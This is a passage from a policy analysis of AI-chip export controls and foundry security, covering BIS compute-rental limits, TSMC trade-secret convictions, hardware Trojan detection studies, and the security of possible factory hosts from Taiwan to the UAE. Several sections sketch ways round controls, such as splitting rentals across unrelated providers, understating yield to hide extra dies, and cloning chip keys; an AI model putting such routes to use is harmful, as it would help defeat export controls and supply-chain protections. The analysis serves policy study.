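A Chinese company can use a chip without possessing it by renting time on servers in another country over the internet. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, described chips sitting lawfully in Johor, Malaysia, "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

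Since 19 November a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or owned by one. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The limit applies to the computing power available to those customers, not to the size of the whole data centre. For the H100:

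12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore offer Chinese companies 757 H100s without passing the limit, but not 758. National Law Review (2026) gives the equivalent numbers for other products:

| Product | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
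| NVIDIA GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| NVIDIA GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks is a small installation by current standards. Chinese customers can still do ordinary business computing below the threshold, but training a leading model below it would be difficult. If the parties file a report, BIS also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays.

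The seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot tell it, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Morrison Foerster notes that the control also covers later changes of use, so an operator that installs chips for a Malaysian bank may need a licence before renting them to a Chinese AI company. Data centres that already exceeded the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027, to continue the service.

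BIS counts "linked" data centres that pool their resources together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several of its sites. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers without any of them reaching the limit. It would then have 3,500 chips, although it could not easily use them together to train one large model.

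Intermediaries are harder to deal with. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads the rule to cover a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company. The data centre's operator can see who pays for its servers and perhaps who owns that customer, but may have no way to find out who will receive the finished model.

National Law Review points out that the restriction's terms also do not cover a Chinese company that rents chips installed in the United States, because those chips have not been exported.

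## What can be stolen, copied or altered inside a foreign factory?

Someone inside a plant can copy a customer's design or the factory's own methods, have extra chips made, or alter the chips themselves. None of this requires buying anything, whereas smugglers who buy finished servers leave invoices and shipping papers behind. Taiwanese courts have sent people to prison for copying a factory's methods, but the evidence for altered chips comes mainly from experiments.

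### A customer's design

To steal the layout of a chip such as Rubin, a thief has to read the file somewhere it exists in usable form. At a foundry, that includes the computers of the engineers who prepare the photomasks, so the thief doesn't need to enter the cleanroom or touch a chip.

A chip's design file is more useful for finding weaknesses than for making copies, because it shows how the chip protects its keys and checks its firmware. Anyone planning to alter the chip would need to understand these protections, so stealing the design can be a first step towards attacking the hardware.

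A stock count won't reveal that a design file was copied, because the original is still there. The best evidence is usually the foundry's own record of who opened the file. If a TSMC employee copied Rubin's layout, NVIDIA would probably find out only if TSMC noticed and told it.

Checking chips for alterations can itself expose the design. According to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026), establishing trust in a chip requires a complete teardown and a comparison with a layout of known origin. If a laboratory holds that layout, it could be stolen from there too. The paper proposes training image-reading software on heavily distorted designs. An outside laboratory could then use the software to trace the circuits in its own images without seeing the original designs, and leave the final comparison to the designer.

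### The factory's own know-how

Process know-how is harder to protect than a chip layout because many engineers need parts of it every day. The best-documented theft involved TSMC's 2nm process, the generation after the 3nm process used for Rubin.

Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC's Fab 12 on yield, the share of dies that come out good. He then joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, a TSMC supplier and a subsidiary of Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment. According to prosecutors cited in Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information, including data on the equipment that etches 2nm wafers. He wanted to help his new employer improve its machines and win more of TSMC's orders.

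The thefts took very little technical skill. Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft* describes them from the court's summary of facts. In August 2023 Wu Ping-chun, a TSMC engineer, opened a 2nm file on his work laptop in a meeting room at the company's headquarters and let Chen Li-ming photograph the screen. Ko Yi-ping did much the same at home in May 2025, using remote access. Another employee, Chen Wei-chieh, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password and sent Chen Li-ming images of files on the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2nm.

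The court gave its verdict on 27 April 2026, and the Supreme Court rejected two appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*.

| Defendant | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer, then at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years in prison |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | 6 years in prison |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years in prison |
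| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years in prison |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee | 10 months, suspended, and a fine of NT$1 million for destroying evidence; still appealing in July 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Company | Fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended if it pays the same total to TSMC and the treasury |

Tokyo Electron Taiwan said it would not appeal, as Wen-Yee Lee (2026), in *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*, reported.

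TSMC filed a complaint on 8 July 2025 after its monitoring system detected "abnormal access" to confidential files, according to Bruyas (2026), in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*. This was nearly two years after the first photographs were taken. The system also seems to have missed the leak of the most advanced process, since Bruyas reports that prosecutors credited Chen Li-ming with identifying Chen Wei-chieh. When someone logs in with a borrowed password, the log identifies the wrong person. The logs became useful once investigators knew whom to look for. In a detention order of March 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (2026) listed TSMC's account and monitoring records among the evidence against Chen Wei-chieh. The court also noted that he had replaced his phone and work computer after learning of the investigation.

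The extent of the harm from the theft is debatable. TSMC told the court that its secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and its Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron said that neither its own inquiry nor the court had found any organisational involvement. *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Chan, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance", but found that he had still put Taiwan's economic security at risk. Data about one kind of machine covers only a small part of a manufacturing process. But Tokyo Electron also sells equipment to TSMC's competitors, so any improvement based on TSMC's secrets could eventually have reached them.

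Two other cases involve different recipients, and neither had led to a conviction when it was reported. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that the case links managers to a Chinese company that analyses semiconductor materials, and grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network with ties to China's military. According to Domino Theory, prosecutors have also been investigating Lo Wei-jen, a former executive whom TSMC accuses of leaking secrets to Intel. A foundry therefore has to worry about suppliers and competitors in friendly countries as well as China.

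### Chips that nobody ordered

A foundry that has a customer's masks can print more dies than the customer ordered. A machine operator would struggle to do this alone, because an advanced wafer spends months in the plant and a central system schedules its route from machine to machine. A production planner or manager could do it more easily, since someone has to start the extra wafers or explain why they were needed.

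Understating the yield would hide extra dies without any extra wafers. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 wafers of Rubin dies, with about 60 dies on each, and someone reports the yield as one percentage point below its true value:

1,000 × 60 × 0.01 = 600 dies

Each Rubin processor uses two dies, so this is enough for 300 processors, or slightly more than four of NVIDIA's largest racks. Yields can easily vary by more than a percentage point between batches, so the false figure alone might not attract attention.

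Turning those dies into accelerators would be harder. The 300 processors would need 2,400 stacks of high-bandwidth memory and space on a packaging line, both of which are scarce and closely tracked. A buyer who could package the dies elsewhere would avoid that obstacle, as Huawei did with the dies it got through Sophgo. If someone asked NVIDIA to service the chips, it might also notice serial numbers it had never issued. Chips that left the plant without a valid identity key would fail attestation, but that might not matter to an owner who never requested it.

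The main harm is that these chips would have no lawful buyer on record and no export paperwork for an investigator to follow. To catch the fraud earlier, the designer would have to reconcile the counts of dies started, rejected, packaged and shipped, which is called die accounting.

For now, overproduction is probably a smaller problem than false orders. Sophgo placed an ordinary order with TSMC, and the smugglers in the American prosecutions bought from ordinary sellers. People who can get chips by lying about the customer have little reason to take the extra risk of corrupting a factory.

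### Altered circuits and stolen keys

A *hardware Trojan* is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuitry. It could leak data, weaken the barriers between users, or make the chip fail under particular conditions, and a software update cannot remove it.

An attacker can alter a chip without the whole factory taking part. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can change an honest designer's files before the foundry makes the masks. The attacker could be an intruder in the foundry's computers or an employee with access to the files. They exclude a wholly malicious foundry because no practical defence works against an attacker with unlimited control of production.

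Ordinary testing gives limited protection. Test programs check that a chip does what it should, and a Trojan that stays dormant until a rare condition occurs can pass every test. Dorschel and colleagues still recommend electrical testing, which is cheaper than physical inspection, but only as a supplement to it.

Tampering with a chip's keys requires access to the equipment that loads them or signs their certificates. Someone with a copy of a chip's secret key could make another device impersonate that chip. A customer might then send confidential data to a machine that only appeared to be secure, or an inspector checking remotely might accept a false answer about where a chip was. Examining the real chip under a microscope would not reveal the copying, because its circuitry would still match NVIDIA's design. The evidence would be in the records, such as one identity in use in two places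 or more certificates than chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance with AI rules, covers the related problem of an inspector who trusts neither a chip's designer nor its manufacturer. Generating keys securely is difficult in that case, and the designer could misuse its authority to sign new firmware. Comparing the chip with its design is not enough, because the design might contain a back door. An American designer using a Taiwanese foundry has an easier task, since it can at least trust its own layout.

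### What inspection can find

The most direct way to find altered circuitry is to take a chip apart and compare it with the design file. In 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested how well this works on four chips, one from each of the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre process generations. They photographed the circuitry from the back with a scanning electron microscope, and their software compared each *standard cell*, a ready-made block that performs a simple function, with the cell in the design file. To simulate sabotage without manufacturing altered chips, one team changed the design files so that they no longer matched the genuine chips, and another team looked for the differences.

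Dorschel and colleagues re-analysed the images with a method of their own, which compares the positions of small vertical connections called vias. They give both sets of results for 24 replaced cells, six in each chip:

| Process | Puschner: found | Puschner: missed | Puschner: false alarms | Dorschel: missed | Dorschel: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | More than 5,000 |
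| 40nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28nm | 3 | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The original method found 21 of the 24 replacements, and all three misses were in the newest chip. The newer method found all 24, but it raised many false alarms at 65nm because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias.

Finding all 24 replacements does not show that the method would catch every swap, because the original team had not chosen replacements that were especially hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues compared the cells available to designers at each node and found five pairs at 28nm that perform different functions but have identical via patterns. A swap within one of those pairs would have escaped their method too, so better microscopes would solve only part of the problem. On their scale, where 1 means identical, the average similarity between cells was between 0.35 and 0.373 at the three older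 nodes and 0.5 at 28nm.

A designer can avoid this problem, however, by not using the cells that look alike. Excluding the nine cell types in those five pairs increased the area of a 28nm test design by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. The designer has to check each set of cells only once, and can do so from the foundry's data without a microscope.

None of this research tested a chip as advanced as Rubin. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become still harder to tell apart as they shrink, though they examined only one 28nm chip. They also expect their method to work at newer nodes as long as the vias remain visible. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* reports that a change of node, manufacturer or microscope settings can make the image-reading software unreliable, so it may need retraining after each change.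 An accelerator also has vastly more cells than these research chips, so even at the same false-alarm rate, analysts would have far more to check by hand.

Inspection at this level usually destroys the chip. X-ray methods can avoid that, but those with the highest resolution need a particle accelerator. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), strong methods need specialised facilities, skilled analysts and a lot of time per device, so most organisations rely on functional checks.

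Inspecting a sample works well against some attacks and badly against others. An alteration in the masks appears in every die printed from them, so a single teardown could expose it if the method can see that kind of change. An alteration that affects only some chips is much easier to miss. If 1% of a large shipment were altered, the chance that a random sample of 20 would include at least one altered chip is:

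1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

To raise that chance to 95%, the laboratory would have to destroy about 300 chips.

### How likely is alteration?

Theft of know-how is certain to happen again, because people have already been convicted of it and many others have both the access and a motive. The evidence for malicious alteration at an allied leading-edge foundry is much weaker. The 2023 experiment used genuine chips, Dorschel and colleagues did not make any altered chips, and American officials justify precautions largely by pointing to the opportunities an attacker would have.

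An allied foundry also has strong reasons not to sabotage a customer's chips. TSMC depends on customers who send it their most valuable secrets, and one proven case of sabotage could drive them away. A bribed employee or a foreign intelligence service wouldn't share that concern, but would have to understand an unfamiliar design, act before the masks were made and wait months for the result. Attacking the software on a finished server would often be simpler.

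Few cases of altered chips are known, but that is only weak evidence of safety, because few buyers take chips apart and even the best methods can miss a careful change. Alteration is probably much less likely than theft, but a successful attempt could affect every chip of one model. That risk may justify expensive checks for military systems, where an enemy has more reason to prepare years ahead, but not for every commercial data centre.

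### Trusted foundries and measured assurance

The Pentagon first dealt with this risk by choosing which factories made its sensitive chips. Under its Trusted Foundry programme, which began in 2004, IBM made them at American plants with vetted staff and controlled access. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredited other companies for chip design, mask-making, packaging and testing. This reduced the need to inspect every chip, but it depended on suitable companies continuing to offer the technology the Pentagon needed.

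In 2015 IBM sold its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, which was owned by an Abu Dhabi government investment company. GlobalFoundries kept working for the Pentagon but stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018. The Eisenhower School's *Warfighter Advantage* (2025), a student report from the US National Defense University, describes it as a supplier of secure "legacy chips", which are made with older processes. These chips suit many weapons, which stay in service for decades, but are of little use for running large AI models.

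The Pentagon could not simply order a modern replacement. An advanced plant costs tens of billions of dollars and needs enormous orders to pay for itself. The Eisenhower School notes that defence demand is now a small part of the market and has limited influence over it. If the Pentagon had insisted on trusted plants for everything, it would have had to accept much slower processors than a commercial cloud company could buy.

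From about 2020, Pentagon officials promoted *quantifiable assurance*, which relies on measured evidence about a chip rather than on the status of the factory. The evidence can include protected design files, production records, test results and teardowns of samples. A programme office decides how much evidence it needs based on what would happen if the chip failed, so a missile's guidance computer would need more than an office server. In principle, this lets the Pentagon use commercial plants that also serve other customers.

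The measurements are only as reliable as the methods behind them. The foundry itself produces many of the records, and the experiments at 28nm give no detection rate that a buyer could apply to a 3nm accelerator. The US government also still cares where chips are made. In 2024 it awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for the military in the United States.

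### The purchasing ban of December 2027

Congress has chosen to exclude some Chinese manufacturers rather than rely on measurement. From 23 December 2027, section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronic products or services that include chips from the foundry SMIC or two memory makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies. The Secretary of Commerce or Defense can add other companies with links to the government of China or another listed country.

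The FAR Council (2026), which writes federal purchasing rules, has proposed how to apply most of this ban. It argues that adversaries have "numerous opportunities" to introduce back doors during production, and that these become much harder to find once a chip is inside a larger product. For critical systems, the ban also covers equipment that uses another product containing a banned chip. For example, an agency could not buy a drone's ground control station for such a system if the drone contained a banned chip.

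Under the proposal, a company bidding for a contract must make a "reasonable inquiry" into where its chips come from and certify the result. If it later finds or suspects a banned chip, it must tell the government within 72 hours, although the statute would have allowed up to 60 days. The proposal covers even the smallest purchases. Agencies may keep equipment they already own, and commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028.

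A Rubin processor made by TSMC would not fall under the ban, but the server containing it might, because a server also has many cheaper chips that control power, cooling and storage, and the seller may not know who made each one. The proposed rule lets contractors rely on suppliers' certificates unless they have reason to doubt them, and it doesn't require anyone to open a chip. A supplier could therefore sell a banned part with a false certificate, much as a customer can get a die from a foundry with a false statement.

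The ban also covers only government purchases. A private company can still use servers with SMIC's chips in its own data centre, although the proposal would require the banned manufacturers to tell non-government customers about the chips if they work as federal contractors or subcontractors.

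## Does it matter which country hosts the factory?

The federal purchasing ban depends on which company made the chips, but the factory's location also matters. The host government decides whether smuggling chips out of the country is a crime, how severely to punish theft from the plant, and whether American inspectors can visit. Location also determines who could blockade or bomb the plant, and export licence conditions cannot change that.

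A rough comparison of the main hosts and candidates looks like this:

| Host | Its own law on AI-chip exports | Protection of technology | Exposure to coercion or attack | American checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Controls promised in 2026, with no start date | Strong; courts have jailed thieves | Very high | Need consent; recent cooperation on smuggling |
| South Korea | Can list chips; few other powers | Strong; a special law covers industrial technology | High | Need consent |
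| Japan | Can list chips; few other powers | Licences for chipmaking equipment | Moderate | Need consent |
| China (foreign-owned plants) | Broad powers, in Beijing's hands | Weak from Washington's point of view | Plants already under Chinese authority | Conditions on annual licences |
| United Arab Emirates | Untested for chip factories | Untested | High | Companies have discussed American oversight |
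| United States | Full | American courts | Low | Direct |

The last column is supported by the least public evidence. No published agreement appears to give American officials a right to enter a chip plant in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

### Taiwan's export law

Taiwanese companies need a permit to export what the government calls strategic high-tech commodities. The economy ministry grants one only after confirming that the goods will not help spread weapons of mass destruction, an official told Kao (2025) in *Taiwan to add 18 items to tech export control list*. The ministry bases its list on international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and dual-use goods.

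Those agreements adapt slowly to products like AI accelerators. Allen and Goldston point out that every Wassenaar member, including Russia, must agree to add an item to the control list, and that this can take up to three years. The arrangement also forbids controls aimed at a particular country.

Taiwan has gone further by naming buyers. In June 2025 it added 601 entities, including Huawei and SMIC, to its list of restricted recipients, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025). WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) reports that the additions brought the list to 10,844 names and drew mainly on the lists of the United Nations and friendly countries. Until then, according to Allen and Goldston, no American ally had publicly restricted sales to Chinese AI and chip companies in this way.

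The listing would not have stopped the Sophgo orders, because Sophgo presented itself as an independent customer and TSMC already refused to supply Huawei. According to MLex, the permit requirement applies to controlled items, so its effect also depends on which items the ministry has listed as controlled. The list of companies has gaps too. A Taiwan-based researcher cited in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) urged the government to review companies that Washington had listed before 2022, though not to copy every American designation automatically.

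More seriously, sending AI chips to China without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China as part of US trade deal*. Officials could warn a seller that the shipment might break American rules, but prosecutors had to charge smugglers under other laws, which they have been willing to do. Taiwanese authorities raided Super Micro's Taipei offices while investigating smuggled NVIDIA B300 processors and later indicted nine people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

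Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, says Taiwan will add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its control list as part of its commitments under its 2026 trade agreement with the United States. Smuggling them to China could then bring up to five years in prison and a fine of around $92,500. Kung would not give a starting date. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry intends to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule.

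Some legislators from Taiwan's governing party want heavier penalties for unlicensed exports of specified chips, materials and equipment to China. Their bill would set prison terms of up to ten years, including for goods sent through a third country, according to *台湾研议扩大先进半导体对陆出口管制* (2026), a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The ministry replied that existing law already lets it announce new controls. Liu Meng-chun, an analyst quoted in the report, expects the controls to cover mainly high-end chips and particular uses, and doubts that Taiwan can fully enforce them.

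A Taiwanese customs officer who finds a rack of accelerators bound for Shenzhen may currently have no local offence to investigate unless someone has also falsified a document. If such shipments were a crime under Taiwanese law, local police could use local evidence without waiting for an American case, which would help even if enforcement were imperfect.

The government still seems to regard American licences mainly as the American customer's responsibility. In November the ministry said that Taiwan's chip and server makers mostly manufacture to order, so the customer in the United States would apply to BIS, according to UDN's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026). That describes NVIDIA's orders at TSMC well enough, but a Taiwanese assembler that sells a finished rack to a company in Malaysia may have to apply itself.

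### Keeping the newest processes at home

Taiwan also controls what its chipmakers build abroad. Kung said in February 2026 that several departments jointly assess the security and industrial effects of a large overseas investment before the government approves it, according to *Тайван пред дилема* (Fakti, 2026), a Bulgarian news report that cites Taiwan's Economic Daily News. *KMT to propose legislative oversight for advanced chip technology exports* (Wang and Shih, 2026) reports that a chip security law proposed by the opposition Kuomintang would keep the most advanced research and production in Taiwan, limit the size of overseas factories and ban exports of advanced chip technology without legislative approval.

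A party adviser who once worked as a TSMC engineer defended the bill as protection against foreign pressure and bad political decisions, and cited recent suspected leaks. Kung argued that the bill would backfire because companies that could not use Taiwanese technology in their foreign plants might move their research abroad, and Taiwan would lose the technology the law was meant to keep there.

Kung's argument is plausible for a company with TSMC's resources, although moving thousands of experienced engineers would be slow and expensive. The policy of confining a new process to Taiwan helps American security by leaving fewer sites where a thief could copy the process, but hurts it by keeping the newest production in the place most exposed to war.

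In practice, TSMC's production abroad has lagged well behind its production in Taiwan. The company held a ceremony to begin mass production of 3nm chips in Tainan on 29 December 2022, according to a photograph caption in CFR's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*. Its first Arizona plant began volume production almost two years later, on the older N4 process. The United States was therefore getting the previous generation even without the Kuomintang's bill.

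### Blockade and invasion

TSMC has built plants in Japan, Germany and the United States partly to reduce the risk of concentrating production in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, according to the Taipei Times' *TSMC evaluates advanced fab in UAE* (2025).

A blockade of Taiwan could stop chip production without damaging the plants. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and its chip plants need a steady supply of foreign chemicals, gases and spare parts. Finished processors have to leave by sea or air. Other foundries could not make up the loss of TSMC's output, even if they had the right process and NVIDIA had a design ready for it.

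If China invaded Taiwan, its forces might also seize masks, recipes and partly finished wafers, and detain some of the engineers. They would probably struggle to keep a leading-edge plant running, because the machines depend on parts, software and technicians from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Even so, captured records could save Chinese foundries years of experiments.

No one can reliably estimate the probability of either event, so the case for preparing rests on the size of the loss. Buyers could prepare only by stockpiling chips or having factories elsewhere.

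### South Korea and Japan

Allen and Goldston conclude that American allies can generally put advanced chips on their control lists but lack most of the other powers that BIS uses. Japan's list of restricted buyers, for example, covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, so a Chinese cloud company with no known weapons work would not qualify. Japan also has no meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

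Companies have already used that last gap. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston found that Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, which the Japanese control did not cover. A company could likewise move production of an AI component to a third country, and then only the American rule might still apply.

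Allied controls can also take effect late. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September, respectively. Chinese imports of such equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from those two countries. Japan's controls covered 23 types of equipment. The United States generally presumes that export license applications for China will be refused, but Japan did not plan to do the same, according to a Reuters report.

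South Korea is better at protecting know-how. Its industrial technology law has let the government block transfers to China that would weaken Korean companies, even where nobody saw a link to weapons. That helps protect the know-how behind HBM, which comes mainly from South Korea. But the law does not stop companies from selling the memory itself, as Samsung's earlier sales of HBM to Chinese buyers showed. The American controls of December 2024 cover HBM sold from South Korea. Washington left open an exemption if Seoul adopts equivalent rules, but for now only American law restricts these sales.

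Both countries are safer hosts than Taiwan, though South Korea's plants are within range of North Korean missiles. Its chipmakers are also vulnerable to commercial pressure because they have many factories in China. James Jungbok Lee's *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (2026) describes how China's state-run Global Times urged these companies to resist American demands, saying that Seoul was bearing the burden of Washington's strategy. Lee thinks Beijing has an obvious motive for saying so, but that the complaint has some substance.

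*TSMC flags delays in Japan after 'warm' talks with Trump* (Wu, 2025) reported that TSMC had delayed a second plant in Kumamoto Prefecture, where it already has one, even though Japan looks like the natural place for back-up production. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, blamed traffic, saying that a drive of 10 to 15 minutes now took almost an hour. Wu adds that the company's American plans had made the Japanese plant less urgent. A company has a limited number of experienced managers and engineers, so building faster in Arizona can delay construction in an allied country.

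### Foreign-owned factories in China

The clearest example of the United States licensing a foreign factory itself comes from China, where TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all own plants. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American chipmaking equipment to advanced plants in China. Applied to these three companies, the restriction would have required their suppliers to seek a licence for each machine or part.

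Under *validated end-user* status, BIS approved a particular factory in advance, and American suppliers could then ship eligible goods to it without individual licences. IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools* explains that the factory had to keep certain security commitments in return. The status did not expire annually, so a company could plan purchases several years ahead.

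The Trump administration called the status a "Biden-era loophole" and ended it on 31 December 2025. In its January notice of the change, BIS (2026) names Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries and a Dalian plant still listed under Intel's name although SK Hynix had bought it. TSMC's status for its Nanjing plant expired the same day, according to The Japan News' *Washington Grants TSMC Annual Approval for U.S. Chipmaking Tool Shipments to China* (2026). All three companies received annual licences in time to keep operating.

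BIS calls the replacement a Fab License. The factory's agent in the United States obtains the license, which has a number beginning with H. Before anything ships, the factory gives each supplier that number and any conditions that apply to the supplier. The supplier enters the number in its electronic export filing under a new code, C79. BIS can therefore link each shipment from the United States to one factory and one set of terms.

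The licence covers most kinds of controlled goods but excludes the most advanced lithography machines and items controlled for missile or crime-control reasons. It also limits quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). In August 2025 the Commerce Department said it did not intend to approve equipment for upgrades, so in effect the factories can only maintain what they have.

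SK Hynix is in a dispute with the US Commerce Department over expanding its plant in Dalian, China, which makes NAND memory, the kind that stores data when the power is off. Its American subsidiary Solidigm wants to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and says that it needs more income from Dalian to help pay for them. That would require filling empty cleanroom space in Dalian with American machines. Solidigm's executives have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August, people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS still opposed expansion in late October, but the department had not formally refused. The two sides were negotiating the 2027 maintenance licence separately.

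The annual licence gives the US government power over a factory that it does not own and cannot freely enter. The government can keep the plant at its present size and level of technology, and reconsider every year. But yearly renewal also invites bargaining. Solidigm is in effect offering an American factory in exchange for looser limits on the Chinese one, and Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, said the decision would need "a green light from the White House".

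The published terms mostly concern what goes into the factory. They do not cover how BIS would check which chips come out, who buys them or which employees can copy a process recipe. An accelerator plant would need controls on all of those. The Chinese plants are also an easier problem because none of them makes anything like Rubin. Nanjing produces 16nm and older chips and accounted for about 2.4% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, according to Asia Financial.

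Beijing can also impose its own controls. Allen and Goldston report that China has passed at least five laws since 2020 to build up economic weapons, and that its export law lets it restrict almost anything that endangers "national security or national interests". Even if Washington had granted a licence, Beijing could use those powers to hold back a foreign-owned plant's output or to punish a company for obeying an American condition.

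### What has been proposed in the Gulf?

Gulf governments are buying very large numbers of AI chips but have no leading-edge factory to make them. The most ambitious proposals are for the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 TSMC and Samsung separately considered building plants there, with Emirati money and a leading role for the state investment fund Mubadala. Mubadala said at the time that it had no concrete plans. According to The Decoder, the companies also discussed letting the United States oversee production and shipments.

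TSMC's talks about building in the United Arab Emirates resumed under the Trump administration. Taipei Times reports that by mid-2025 the company had met Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, and officials from MGX, an Emirati investment company. They discussed a six-factory complex like the one in Arizona. Construction was probably years away, and the country had no workforce able to run such a plant.

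Some senior American officials opposed the idea. They feared that it would draw money and managers away from Arizona, and that Emirati ties to China, or Iran's influence in the region, would put the technology at risk. They considered a factory much more dangerous than a data centre run largely by American companies. Washington can license each shipment of chips to a data centre, supervise the building, and withhold later shipments if something goes wrong. A factory would give the Emirates their own source of chips and a workforce that knew how to make them. The United States could not take that knowledge back if the Emirates later moved closer to Beijing.

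This is a good argument, though it overstates how independent such a plant would be. The plant would need American machines, parts and software for as long as it operated, so Washington could gradually halt production by withholding them. However, the knowledge and any stock of finished chips would remain.

In June 2025, a day after that report appeared, Wei said that TSMC had no plans for a plant in the region because it had no customers there. No leading-edge project has followed. MEED's *Gulf chip ambitions focus on design over fabs* (2026) values all the region's semiconductor projects at $833 million, about 0.05% of the $1.68 trillion worldwide total. The money is going mainly into design and assembly.

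In May 2026 the American defence company Lockheed Martin agreed to set up a facility in the Emirates to design and assemble processors from several smaller dies, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes global defence-tech race with Lockheed chip pact* (2026). An Emirati weapons maker plans to use the processors in targeting and guidance systems. The plan covers design and assembly, so the dies would presumably come from foundries elsewhere.

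Oman's plan for a chip plant shows how a new host can misjudge a partner. Intelligence Online's *Chinese fab entrepreneur wooing Oman pursued in Dubai courts by ex-investor* (2026) reports that the country's communications ministry announced the project with a Taiwan-born entrepreneur who has close connections to Beijing and little experience in the industry. Oman came close to committing $250 million, even though the entrepreneur had already abandoned a similar project in the Emirates after government-commissioned checks there raised concerns.

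Data centres have advanced much further. In May, the first 200 megawatts of a planned five-gigawatt campus in the UAE were due online soon, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The country's ambassador in Washington spoke that month of building in a dangerous neighbourhood and of closing security gaps "that were exposed". A damaged data centre is expensive, but its owner can order more chips. Losing a major chip plant would affect every customer waiting for its chips.

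American law would already give the US government some control over any accelerator plant in the Emirates. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the November 2026 licence requirement for the country as covering technology as well as chips. An American designer would therefore need a licence to send its chip layout to an Emirati factory, unless BIS had approved the recipient in advance.

### What Arizona makes, and what still goes to Asia

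TSMC's first plant in Phoenix, Arizona, has been in volume production since late 2024 on the N4 process, part of the 5nm family, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). BOL News' *Trump to headline TSMC's next expansion Phoenix operations event in Arizona* reports that the plant makes NVIDIA's Blackwell processors as well as chips for AMD and Apple. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said in April that the plant's yield was similar to that of the company's Taiwanese plants.

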